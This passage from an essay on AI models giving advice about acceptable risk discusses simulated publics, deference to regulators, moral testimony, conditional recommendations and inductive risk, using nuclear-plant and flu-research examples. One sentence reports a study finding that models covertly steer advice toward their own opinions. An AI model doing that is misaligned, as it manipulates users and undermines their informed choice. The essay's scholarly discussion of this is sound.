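Suppose everyone in the 30 per cent would have rated the answer "accept the plant only if the accident becomes ten times less likely" at least 7 out of 10, but the model left it out. Then at least three of the selected answers must each get a 7 or more from someone in the group. This guarantee is fairly modest, because each answer needs that rating from only one member.

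One selection method that meets this condition gives each of 1,000 simulated people a budget of 1 and requires 100 from those budgets to fill each of the ten places. The rating needed to count as a supporter of an answer starts high and gradually falls. Once an answer's supporters have 100 left between them, the method adds the answer and deducts that amount from their budgets. A group of 300 like-minded people can fill three places, but then has no budget left to crowd out everyone else.

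Nor does anyone have to simulate the whole population. For a population of $n_H$ people, a random sample of this size is enough for an approximate guarantee:

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k\,n_H}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the population a group needs before the guarantee covers it, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The required sample grows only logarithmically with the population, so the whole world needs a sample only about a fifth larger than a country of 50 million does. For 8 billion people, ten places, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, Kraiczy and colleagues give a sample of roughly 9,000. The formula yields about 16,000 for those values, and 9,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, but both numbers are tiny compared with the population. When a question arrives, a program that needs little compute predicts what position each simulated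 person would take, and the model consults only the ten it selects.

The guarantee weakens when the simulations are inaccurate. The paper treats opinions as directions in space, so the angle between two of them measures disagreement. Suppose every member of a group is within an angle $\beta$ of some answer. With perfect simulations and predictions, the group's share of the selected answers will each be within $\beta$ of at least one member. With imperfect ones, that angle grows to

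$$\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest gap between a person's real view and their simulation's answer, and $\eta$ is the largest error in predicting what a simulation will answer. Take $\beta = 10°$ and $\eta = 5°$. If $\alpha$ is 15°, the angle grows to 60°, and if $\alpha$ is 30°, it grows to 90°. A rating in this model is the cosine of the angle, from 1 for full approval to −1 for full rejection. A group that agreed on an answer worth 0.98 to each member is then sure only of answers worth 0.5 to someone in it, or in the second case 0.

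Nobody yet knows how large $\alpha$ is in practice, because measuring it requires people's true preferences. The paper's experiments treated the simulated answers as the truth, so they did not test how well the method represented the real people. The method represented the simulated people better than random selection or a standard clustering technique did, both on questions related to the 2024 American campus protests and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. It succeeded less often as the number of places rose from three to ten.

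The model's simulations may leave out small minorities. If 100,000 people live near the plant in a country of 50 million, they are 0.2 per cent of the population, so a proportional sample would need 500 simulated people to include one of them. Simulating only the neighbours solves that problem, but the choice of population may then determine the answer. Even an accurate count does not show whether a distant majority's acceptance justifies imposing the risk on the neighbours.

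### How accurate simulated publics are

Models do fairly well at predicting how groups answer ordinary survey questions. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published survey results and compared it with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Where a group's answers differed from the national result, Imam's model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84 per cent of the time and the Claude models 79 to 83 per cent. Claude was more accurate on questions that were new to Imam's model. Only 3 to 4 per cent of its predicted answers would have needed to change to match the real ones. Imam sells the system, which is a conflict of interest but not a reason to overstate Claude's accuracy. A bigger limitation for questions about risk is that every model received the national result in advance and had to predict only how groups differed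 from it, whereas nobody knows the national result for the plant.

Without that help, simulations can rely on assumptions about nationality. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated people in 30 European countries answering 42 survey questions. When a model was given only each person's gender, age and birth year, its national averages on a typical question had no relation to the real ones (a correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain. The simulations were almost no use for predicting what any individual thought. Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries, without AI, estimated national levels more accurately than the simulations did. Wang used two small, older models, so current ones may do better.

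A simulated public can also match the real total for every answer but combine the answers in unrealistic ways. It might include the correct number of people who fear reactors and the correct number who hate coal smoke, but nobody who does both, and such people could matter a great deal to a compromise. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real respondents to two American surveys were from the most similar simulated person, relative to their distance from the most similar other real person. A score of 1 would mean the simulations were as good as a second sample of real people. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals gave better scores of 1.16 and 1.25, although this method used totals the models did not have. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 did better, but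 none matched a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of answers.

AI models simulate some groups' opinions less accurately than others'. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that simulated groups vary too little and turn into caricatures. It also cites a finding that models describe a group's spread of opinion better than they simulate it, so asking a model directly to estimate what the public thinks may work better than simulating people's answers.

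There is less evidence about attitudes to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education, income and city of about 1,300 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models predicted more cautious choices between lotteries than the people had made. These models are now old, and Fish and colleagues' work suggests that lotteries are a poor guide to the advice people want. Still, a simulated public with the same bias would turn down plants that the real public would accept.

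Simulations improve when researchers build them from real people's interviews or survey answers. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues in which such simulations matched people's responses 82 to 86 per cent as consistently as the people matched their own responses two weeks later. But researchers who are going to interview people anyway could ask them about the plant directly.

### Uninformed majorities and citizens' assemblies

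Even a perfect poll may record opinions formed in a few seconds, and the result can depend on which question the pollster chose. In a Polish survey described in *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* (2023), liberal respondents thought the benefits of nuclear energy justified its risks but did not want investment to continue, while conservatives thought the benefits did not justify the risks but wanted investment to continue. A model asked what Poles accept could truthfully report either finding. Respondents' answers to both questions were uncorrelated with how safe they believed nuclear energy to be.

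Lack of knowledge explains only part of the gap between the public and experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2007 survey by Siegrist and colleagues of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, which found that the two groups also differed in their values. Overruling a majority because it is uninformed may therefore mean overruling its values as well.

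A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group of people time to become informed. The organisers choose residents at random, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and ask for a judgement only after days of discussion. South Korea's government did something similar in 2017, when it asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting, most of the panel voted to finish them, and the government followed their advice. A model could report such a verdict with far more confidence than a simulated one, because real people who would live with the result had heard the arguments. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and very few of the questions people ask chatbots will ever go to one. Simulations might help the organisers find views they had overlooked.

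### Applying the limits of authorised bodies

If the neighbour lives in Britain, a model that defers to institutions might answer:

> On your figures, this plant's risk of causing a disaster would be ten times the limit in Britain's draft nuclear standard. The people living closest would be right at the existing limit for a member of the public. The draft could still change before the regulator adopts it.

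This answer is the same for every user, whatever they hope to hear. Officials consulted the public on the draft limit, and people who dislike the final version can complain to their elected representatives or vote for different ones.

However, regulators disagree with one another. If the accident would promptly kill everyone within a mile of the plant, the average person there would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. That only just meets the British limit but is 200 times the American safety objective of about 1 in 2 million. The American objectives also set no limit on deaths in a single accident, so a model that deferred to them could not tell an American user how likely a disaster is allowed to be. A model can handle the disagreement by using the limit set by the body with authority over the plant and naming that body.

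Deferring is harder when no limit has been set. Biosafety rules tend to prescribe equipment and procedures without naming a tolerable chance of escape, which is what the committee member reviewing the flu research wants to know. A model could borrow a number from the nuclear industry, but it would be relying on its own judgement that a virus is similar enough to a reactor.

Citing existing limits also doesn't help when people ask what the limits should be, as they often do. The regulator's number is enough for someone who wants to know whether a plant is legal, but not for a legislator's aide who wants to know where the law should set the limit, or for an official who is revising a safety standard. To help either of them, the model would have to look beyond the authorised body for its answer.

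## The case for giving a substantive answer

A university committee reviewing flu research will have to vote whether or not any regulator has named a tolerable chance of the virus escaping. A legislator's aide drafting a bill must decide whether to include a risk limit, and omitting one is also a choice. People facing such decisions often ask a trusted colleague and expect an answer. Supporters of substantive answers want a well-informed AI model to respond as that colleague would, by recommending a level of risk, giving reasons and leaving the decision with the user.

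### What a recommendation adds

A list of considerations does not show how much each one matters. An official who learns that disasters do extra harm and that coal smoke kills people still can't tell which should count for more. A model that recommends a level of acceptable risk has to make a trade-off between them, which the official can then dispute.

Models can also check whether a user's decisions are consistent. Suppose an official would spend $50 million per death averted on reactor safety but refuses to spend $1 million per death averted on filters for coal stations. Moving $50 million from the reactor to the filters would save 50 people instead of one. The official may reply that reactor deaths come all at once. Under the exponent of 1.2 proposed to the NRC in 1980, each death in an accident that kills 100,000 people would count as ten. That would justify spending ten times as much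 per death averted, but the official would still have to justify the remaining factor of five. A neutral model could point out the mismatch but would not recommend moving the money.

Real policies can look just as inconsistent. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note that in the 1990s soldiers enforced quarantines against bubonic plague in India and Zaire, but not against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. Part of that difference has a good explanation, since mosquitoes spread malaria and confining patients would do little to stop it. A model should look for such explanations before it calls a policy inconsistent.

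Another argument is that people can challenge a recommendation only if they can see it. Among the roles for experts that Pielke describes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one, while an honest broker clarifies or widens them. Pielke accepts both roles but warns against "stealth" advocacy, in which experts pass off their preferences as science. A model that avoids recommending anything can still sway users through its choice of facts, and *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. Users may not notice a slanted emphasis, but they can dispute a stated risk limit such as "no more than 1 in 100,000 a year".

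### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Few people would mind if the committee member trusted a virologist about how flu spreads, but many philosophers see something wrong with trusting anyone else about how much risk to strangers is acceptable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers ethical questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions, and distinguishes three ways of relying on it. Taking only facts from the app is not troubling. Letting it work out what one's own values imply is slightly troubling, and more so if the user doesn't know which values it used. Taking the values themselves from the app is the most troubling.

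Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that people who trust a bare moral verdict lack understanding, which includes the ability to explain the verdict and to judge similar cases correctly. Suppose a model tells the committee member that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of escape is too high, and the member simply believes it. If a colleague at the meeting then mentions that an effective vaccine already exists, the member cannot tell whether the limit should change, because they never grasped the reasons for it. Hills adds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but his action lacks moral worth. McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*.

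This objection applies to verdicts that people accept without reasons. Hills does not object to advice that the listener critically assesses, and accepts that people with biased or poor judgement may do better to trust someone else. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that moral advice is not special. A couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They may know all the facts but still want the friend's judgement, because they stand to gain and don't trust their own. A doctor who doesn't trust their own judgement might likewise ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray, and a committee member who works down the corridor from the flu researchers might seek advice for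 the same reason. Sliwa argues that when taking moral advice does seem disturbing, the cause is something else, such as the person's ignorance of something obvious or controversy over the answer. But acceptable risk is controversial, so this defence works better for the committee member with a conflict of interest than for an aide who wants a model to settle how bad a disaster is.

*Moral Deference* argues that if people have a duty to minimise their chance of doing wrong, they must sometimes defer to a moral expert. If the committee member would decide wrongly three times in ten alone but only one time in ten on an expert's advice, deciding alone would triple the chance of a wrong decision. When a vote endangers strangers, avoiding that added risk seems more important than the voter's moral worth, but this argument depends on having good evidence that the adviser's judgement is better.

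Giving reasons helps only if people assess them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one study, participants trusted advice more when they thought it came from a human philosopher, but AI advice changed their judgements just as much. In another, it made no difference whether the AI model had earlier given them sensible or irrelevant advice. In a third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones may have put people off. Someone with a vote on a dangerous experiment may read more carefully than someone deciding a minor dilemma in an online study. Still, the results weaken the claim that users will scrutinise a recommendation because they can see the reasons for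 it.

### Applying the user's values or questioning them

Philosophers have proposed two kinds of artificial moral adviser meant to avoid replacing the user's judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu's version applies the user's own principles, which the user states or the software infers from answers to questions. The software gathers the facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those principles, so all of its advice has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Experts would build in "moral filters" to exclude some principles, so it would not help a user who put no value on their neighbours' lives. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that policymakers could use it in an epidemic to find the most effective measure that still respects privacy and autonomy.

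Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves users too passive, because they can accept a result without understanding how it follows from their values. It also gives them little reason to question those values. In Lara and Deckers' alternative, the user proposes an answer first and the assistant examines it, looking for factual errors, vague terms and bad logic. It might ask the committee member:

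> Would you still accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of escape if the laboratory were abroad and the virus could reach your city? Could safer research also save the lives you expect this research to save in a pandemic? How does this study differ from the one you voted against last year, which had a smaller risk?

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes an assistant that is neutral about substantive values and committed only to standards of good reasoning. Such neutrality is hard to achieve. The question about a foreign laboratory nudges the member towards giving foreigners' lives equal weight, and a question about people who will die without a vaccine would nudge the member towards approval.

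Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, nevertheless prefer the Socratic design. They worry that people who stop practising moral judgement will get worse at it, and they want machines that help users see a point for themselves. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises a different problem for advisers that apply the user's values. Those values often change, and people may not know what they are. *AI Moral Enhancement* doubts that keeping users involved fully removes the danger that they will disengage from moral thinking.

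Lara and Deckers want to make people better at moral reasoning, but someone who has to vote on Thursday mainly needs to vote well. A model could help somewhat with both by asking a few questions before it recommends anything.

### Three recommendations for the plant

A model can recommend a level of risk outright, recommend one with a stated confidence and the strongest opposing case, or make a conditional recommendation. In the replies below, the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, and would replace a coal station whose smoke kills between 10 and 200 people a year. The value premises are in italics.

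An outright recommendation might read:

> Society should accept this plant only if the operator cuts the chance of the accident to 1 in 100,000 a year. *A death in a disaster this large is ten times as bad as a death on its own*, because the survivors also lose their hospitals, schools and local government. By that measure, the plant as designed would do as much harm as 100 separate deaths a year on average, which may be worse than coal. The safer plant would do as much harm as 10 separate deaths a year, which matches the lowest estimate for coal. *Nobody should face a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 for electricity that everyone shares*, and the change would bring the nearest residents' risk down to that level.

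With a stated confidence and the strongest opposing case, it becomes:

> I would cut the chance of the accident to 1 in 100,000 a year before the plant runs, and I am about 60 per cent confident in that. I am sure of the arithmetic but much less sure that *a death in a disaster is ten times as bad as a death on its own*. The strongest objection is that *every death is equally bad*. On that view, we would count 10 deaths a year from the plant as designed and up to 200 from coal, so each year spent on improvements could mean 190 more deaths. I would change my mind if coal killed more than 100 people a year, because *saving lives on that scale matters more than sparing the neighbours a 1 in 10,000 risk*.

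A conditional recommendation leaves the choice of premise to the user:

> If *every death is equally bad*, I would accept the plant as designed, because its 10 expected deaths a year are no more than the lowest estimate for coal. If *a death in a disaster is ten times as bad*, I would accept it as designed only if coal would kill more than 100 people a year, and otherwise ask for the tenfold improvement. If *nobody should face a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000*, I would ask for the improvement regardless of coal's death toll. If *no benefit justifies any chance of losing a city*, I would reject the plant. Which of these, if any, is closest to your view?

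In Pielke's terms, an outright recommendation is advocacy, and a conditional one is close to honest brokering. A recommendation with a stated level of confidence is still advocacy, but it gives the user a basis for disagreeing.

Users can also redo the comparison with their own numbers. If one death in the disaster is as bad as $w$ separate deaths, and coal kills $D$ people a year, the plant as designed does less harm than coal when

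$$10w < D$$

Someone who thinks a disaster makes each death three times as bad should prefer the plant if coal kills more than 30 people a year, unless they also set a separate limit on the risk to neighbours.

The "60 per cent" is harder to interpret. Weather forecasters can check a 60 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rains after such forecasts, but no similar count can show whether a disaster death is ten times as bad. An explanation of what would change the model's answer is more informative than the percentage.

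### Expertise, accountability and uniform advice

Critics doubt that a model has any moral expertise. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the general suspicion of moral deference to the thought that the adviser is no better placed to judge than the person asking. This is a serious objection to the outright recommendation if users take the factor of ten on trust, but it matters less if they examine the argument. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine two colleagues who often joke that the other's statistics are wrong. One day the joke prompts one of them, a biologist, to think again and find a real mistake that the other knew nothing about. Similarly, a user can learn from the point about lost hospitals without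 thinking the model is wise.

Accountability is a harder problem. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow believes that people who give moral advice with authority must be able to "stand behind their words". An engineer who wrongly approves a reactor can lose their career, but a model has nothing comparable to lose. Its developer can answer for it but may have a commercial interest in the advice. A committee member who consults a model before voting on an experiment remains responsible for the vote, and could not easily defend it to an inquiry by saying that a chatbot had approved the experiment. This is a good reason to demand that the model provide an argument the member can repeat and defend.

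Giving millions of people the same advice has its own dangers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared human and AI judgements about who should receive a transplant, warns that reducing moral disagreement to a single output can suppress minority views. It adds that models that rarely defer may push people to decide where they would otherwise hesitate. If one dominant model recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 to every government, they could all make the same mistake and have no country with a different limit to learn from. However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found little agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. This makes advice less uniform, but it also means that the recommendation an official receives could depend on which chatbot the office subscribes to.

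### Who chooses the conditions

A conditional recommendation does better on all three counts. It requires skill at arithmetic and logic more than moral wisdom, the user chooses the value and is responsible for that choice, and users with different values get different advice. It also addresses one of Howell's worries, because the user can see which values the model applied.

But the model still chooses which conditions to list. The reply about the plant lists four, and none covers whether the neighbours consented or who will have to look after the waste. The result also depends on the assumption that the alternative is coal, which the reply does not italicise. If the alternative were a wind farm that killed one person a year, someone who counts every death equally would reject the plant as designed, because 10 deaths are more than one.

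Scientists who advise the public face the same difficulty. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, which is about climate researchers, notes that choosing which policy options to present inevitably involves value judgements, and that scientists who overlook their own values can become stealth advocates. Pielke thinks it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker and would rather leave the job to committees. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, discusses a less demanding ideal, Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some interests over others but tries to help people solve a shared problem instead of narrowing their choices.

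In a conditional recommendation, selecting the conditions is part of deciding how much risk to accept. Users can correct that selection more easily than a hidden bias, because they can add a condition or compare nuclear power with wind instead of coal and get a new answer within seconds. The model can also prompt users to state their priorities before listing conditions. For common questions, a developer could have the conditions drawn up by a committee that includes opponents of nuclear power and people who live near nuclear plants.

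None of this helps a user who finds all four conditions partly convincing and needs to know how to weigh them. A recommendation presented with the strongest case against it at least gives that user one set of weights to argue with. All three replies also treat everything outside the italics as fact, but even choosing a figure between 10 and 200 for coal deaths can involve inductive risk, because it requires judging whether it would be worse to guess too high or too low.

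## Whether facts about risk can be separated from values

A neutral reply and a conditional recommendation both assume that the model can supply the facts and leave the values to people. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether even scientists can separate the two. If they can't, a model's factual report about a reactor or a virus may already favour some values over others.

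In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the point with two factories. One tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and the other tests a sample from a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if both batches are equally likely to be good, it can be reasonable to ship the ball bearings and hold back the vaccine.

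The risk of making such a mistake is called inductive risk, and a little algebra shows how values enter. Let $p$ be the probability that a batch is good, $a$ the harm from shipping a bad batch, and $r$ the loss from scrapping a good one. Shipping has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)a < pr$, which means

$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}$$

If shipping bad ball bearings is 9 times as bad as scrapping good ones, a factory needs to be 90 per cent sure that a batch is good before shipping it. The threshold rises to 99.99 per cent for polio vaccine if shipping live virus is 9,999 times as bad as scrapping good vaccine. No laboratory test can measure how much worse one error is than the other. An AI model that answers "yes" when someone asks whether a laboratory is safe has applied a threshold of this kind, even if nobody at the developer chose one.

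### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey thought Rudner's argument showed that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses. The claim that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A doctor may want to inject a child and a vet may want to inject a pet monkey, and the same evidence could be good enough for the vet but not for the doctor. Since no single verdict suits both, Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each.

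An AI model can give either a probability or a verdict, because it can ask the user what the answer is for. But people repeat and forward what a chatbot tells them, so a probability is usually safer than a verdict that was right only for the user who asked.

Jeffrey admitted that there were serious problems with his view that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. One was that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. Rudner had also already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections.

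MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, considers Rudner's objection harmless because a single probability can take into account uncertainty about what the probability is. Someone who thinks 10 per cent and 30 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure can report 20 per cent. This works if there is a good reason to call them equally likely.

### Choices made before there is a probability

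Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make many of the decisions that matter before they have a probability to report. One example is research on dioxins, a group of pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that became central to how regulators set limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards.

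If a pathologist classes every doubtful growth as cancer, dioxins will look more dangerous than they are and companies will pay for unnecessary controls, while classing them all as harmless may expose the public to unsafe levels of dioxin. The usual safeguard is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologists, but in this case the higher doses had left visible liver damage, which could reveal the dose.

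The researchers also had to choose a model of how harm depends on dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which could mean that small doses are safe. But each group had only about 50 rats, too few to detect one extra cancer per 100 rats. Scientists who assume a safe threshold and those who assume every dose carries some risk can therefore both cite the same data.

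For Douglas, values have a legitimate role only in deciding which error to risk when the evidence is uncertain. They are not evidence themselves, so wanting dioxins to be harmless is no reason to believe that they are. An AI model makes similar choices about which error to risk when it summarises research, because it has to decide which studies to trust and how to describe a doubtful result.

### A worked example: one experiment, two averages

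Suppose the member of the university committee asks a model about the flu experiment. In this invented example, specialists put the yearly chance that the work causes a pandemic between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. A pandemic would kill 10 million people, so the expected deaths run from 10 to 1,000 a year. The research would save an expected 100 lives a year.

Someone who wants a single number could take the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is the square root of their product, or the ordinary arithmetic mean:

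$$\sqrt{10^{-6}\times 10^{-4}} = 10^{-5} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{-6}+10^{-4}}{2} = 5.05\times 10^{-5}$$

The geometric mean gives 100 expected deaths a year, which equals the number of lives the research saves, while the arithmetic mean gives 505, about five times as many. The conclusion therefore depends on which average is used, but a reader who saw only the final number would not know that anyone had made a choice.

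There are reasons for each. Analysts often use a geometric mean when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because it keeps the largest from swamping the rest. The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who wants the expected number of deaths and thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. Those equal odds are an assumption, however. If $w$ is the chance that the higher estimate is right, the research breaks even when

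$$10(1-w) + 1{,}000w = 100$$

which gives $w = 1/11$. A committee that cares only about expected deaths should reject the research if it gives the higher estimate even a 1 in 10 chance of being right.

An analyst with good evidence can determine whether $w$ is 5 per cent or 50 per cent without making any moral judgement. With poor evidence, the analyst has to choose a value that could easily be wrong, which creates the inductive risk Douglas describes. If the value is too low, more people may die in a pandemic, but if it is too high, people may die because the research never happened.

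### Reporting the whole range

The model could avoid choosing by reporting the whole range. The philosopher Gregor Betz defended this kind of advice in 2013, arguing that scientists can keep moral and political values out of their findings by hedging them, such as by giving a range, stating an assumption or saying only that something is possible. They can weaken a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns, then leave the decision to people with democratic authority. Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Under its guidance, authors should state probabilities only where the evidence supports them, and otherwise make weaker claims. MacGillivray similarly recommends running several models, varying uncertain inputs, and putting values into a separate, explicit analysis of the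 decision.

The range is more useful to the committee member than either average because it shows that the research passes if the chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 100,000 and fails if it is above. Members can then argue about whether their laboratory's risk is above or below that threshold. A member who counts expected deaths and a member who wants to avoid the worst case can both use the same report.

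But they can't decide how to vote from the range alone, and the range depends on numbers that are held fixed in the example. If a pandemic would kill 1 million people instead of 10 million, the research would at worst break even. Somebody also had to decide which estimates to include in the range.

### Published estimates of laboratory-caused pandemics

Published estimates differ far more than the invented ones. In 2014 the American public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year a laboratory works on dangerous flu viruses that spread easily between people, it has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, replied in 2015 that the chance for his laboratory was less than 1 in 33 billion a year.

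Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk of a widespread outbreak from the rate of recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories, about two for every 1,000 laboratory-years. They multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would set off such an outbreak. Fouchier objected that an average laboratory was the wrong comparison, and he lowered the estimate to account for extra precautions in Rotterdam, such as stricter containment and vaccinated staff. Multiplying several such factors quickly gives a very small number, but the result is reliable only if the precautions fail independently, and a careless laboratory might neglect all of them at once.

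If a pandemic killed 10 million people, these estimates would imply anything from less than one expected death in 3,000 years to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Adding Fouchier's figure to the two estimates in the example would lower the geometric mean from 100 expected deaths to about 1.4, but the arithmetic mean only from 505 to 337. The research would then be favoured under the geometric mean but still not under the arithmetic mean. Whether to include one disputed study can therefore matter as much as how to average the others.

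Such a wide range also illustrates an objection that *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) raises to Betz's defence. Very few useful claims about climate or disease are as certain as the claim that coal burns. To be that certain, a scientist may have to widen a forecast until nobody can act on it, for instance by predicting that average temperatures will change by between −5°C and 15°C this century. Ward and Creel still favour hedging in many cases, because a hedged claim can rest on standards of evidence that more people share. This aim is more modest than freedom from values, and a model can achieve it more often.

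Advisers also have to put their findings into words that decision-makers can use. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to do this. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concludes that, for practical reasons like this, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. A chatbot that turns "1 in 100,000 a year" into "very unlikely" makes the risk sound negligible, although in a population of 10 million it means 100 expected deaths a year.

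### Current policy on the research

The US government no longer leaves this decision to university committees for federally funded research. Its new policy, dated 20 July 2026, ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility among them, so the committee's flu experiment would probably be ineligible for that support. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes "clear cases" in which the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. Although worded as a finding of fact, this judgment also depends on how much weight the government gives to a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

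CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. A federal board will review doubtful proposals, and officials are considering how to manage privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

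Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the previous rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the potential consequences of the research. Officials therefore have to classify doubtful experiments much as the pathologists classified doubtful growths. If they call too many dangerous, they stop useful research, and if they call too few dangerous, they fund an experiment that could start a pandemic. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter rules, warning that the policy could be too lax or too strict. A model asked whether a study is "dangerous" faces the same problem, even though the question sounds purely factual.

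### How much of the neutral position survives

Badano, in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, sees a consensus emerging among philosophers of science that scientific inquiry cannot be free of value judgements. That alone does not justify having a model recommend a risk level. Stamenkovic (2024) argues that values should influence the acceptance of scientific claims as little as possible, even if their influence cannot be zero. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes something close to a conditional recommendation, in which advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several policies to serve different goals.

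A model can therefore still decline to choose society's risk level, but it should not present its factual summary as free of judgement. It should add the factual choices that could change the answer to its list of conditions. For the committee member, it might write:

> On these figures, the research saves more lives than it takes if the yearly chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 100,000. The estimates I used run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. If you count only expected deaths and think there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the higher estimate is right, you should vote against the research. I left out a much lower estimate because it describes one laboratory with unusual precautions. If yours has the same precautions, that estimate deserves some weight. I also assumed that a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and a milder virus would make the research look better.

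Leaving out the low estimate is a judgement that the committee member can see and reverse, as is the choice of conditions. Listing every such judgement would make the reply too long to read, so the model has to select the ones most likely to change the vote.

Reporting the facts about a risk without judging whether it is acceptable works best where the evidence is good, as it is for ordinary reactor accidents. Two careful analysts with different values should give similar estimates there. For an engineered virus, they have far more choice about which assumptions to use, so the assumptions behind an AI system's report of "the facts" may already determine much of the answer about how much risk to accept.

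## Who may set a risk level for other people

Even if the university committee agreed on every estimate, its vote on the flu research would set a risk for people who have no seat on it. A regulator who licenses a reactor also sets a risk for the people living nearby. There are two simple principles for when anyone may impose a risk on others, and both have obvious problems.

### Consent and total benefit

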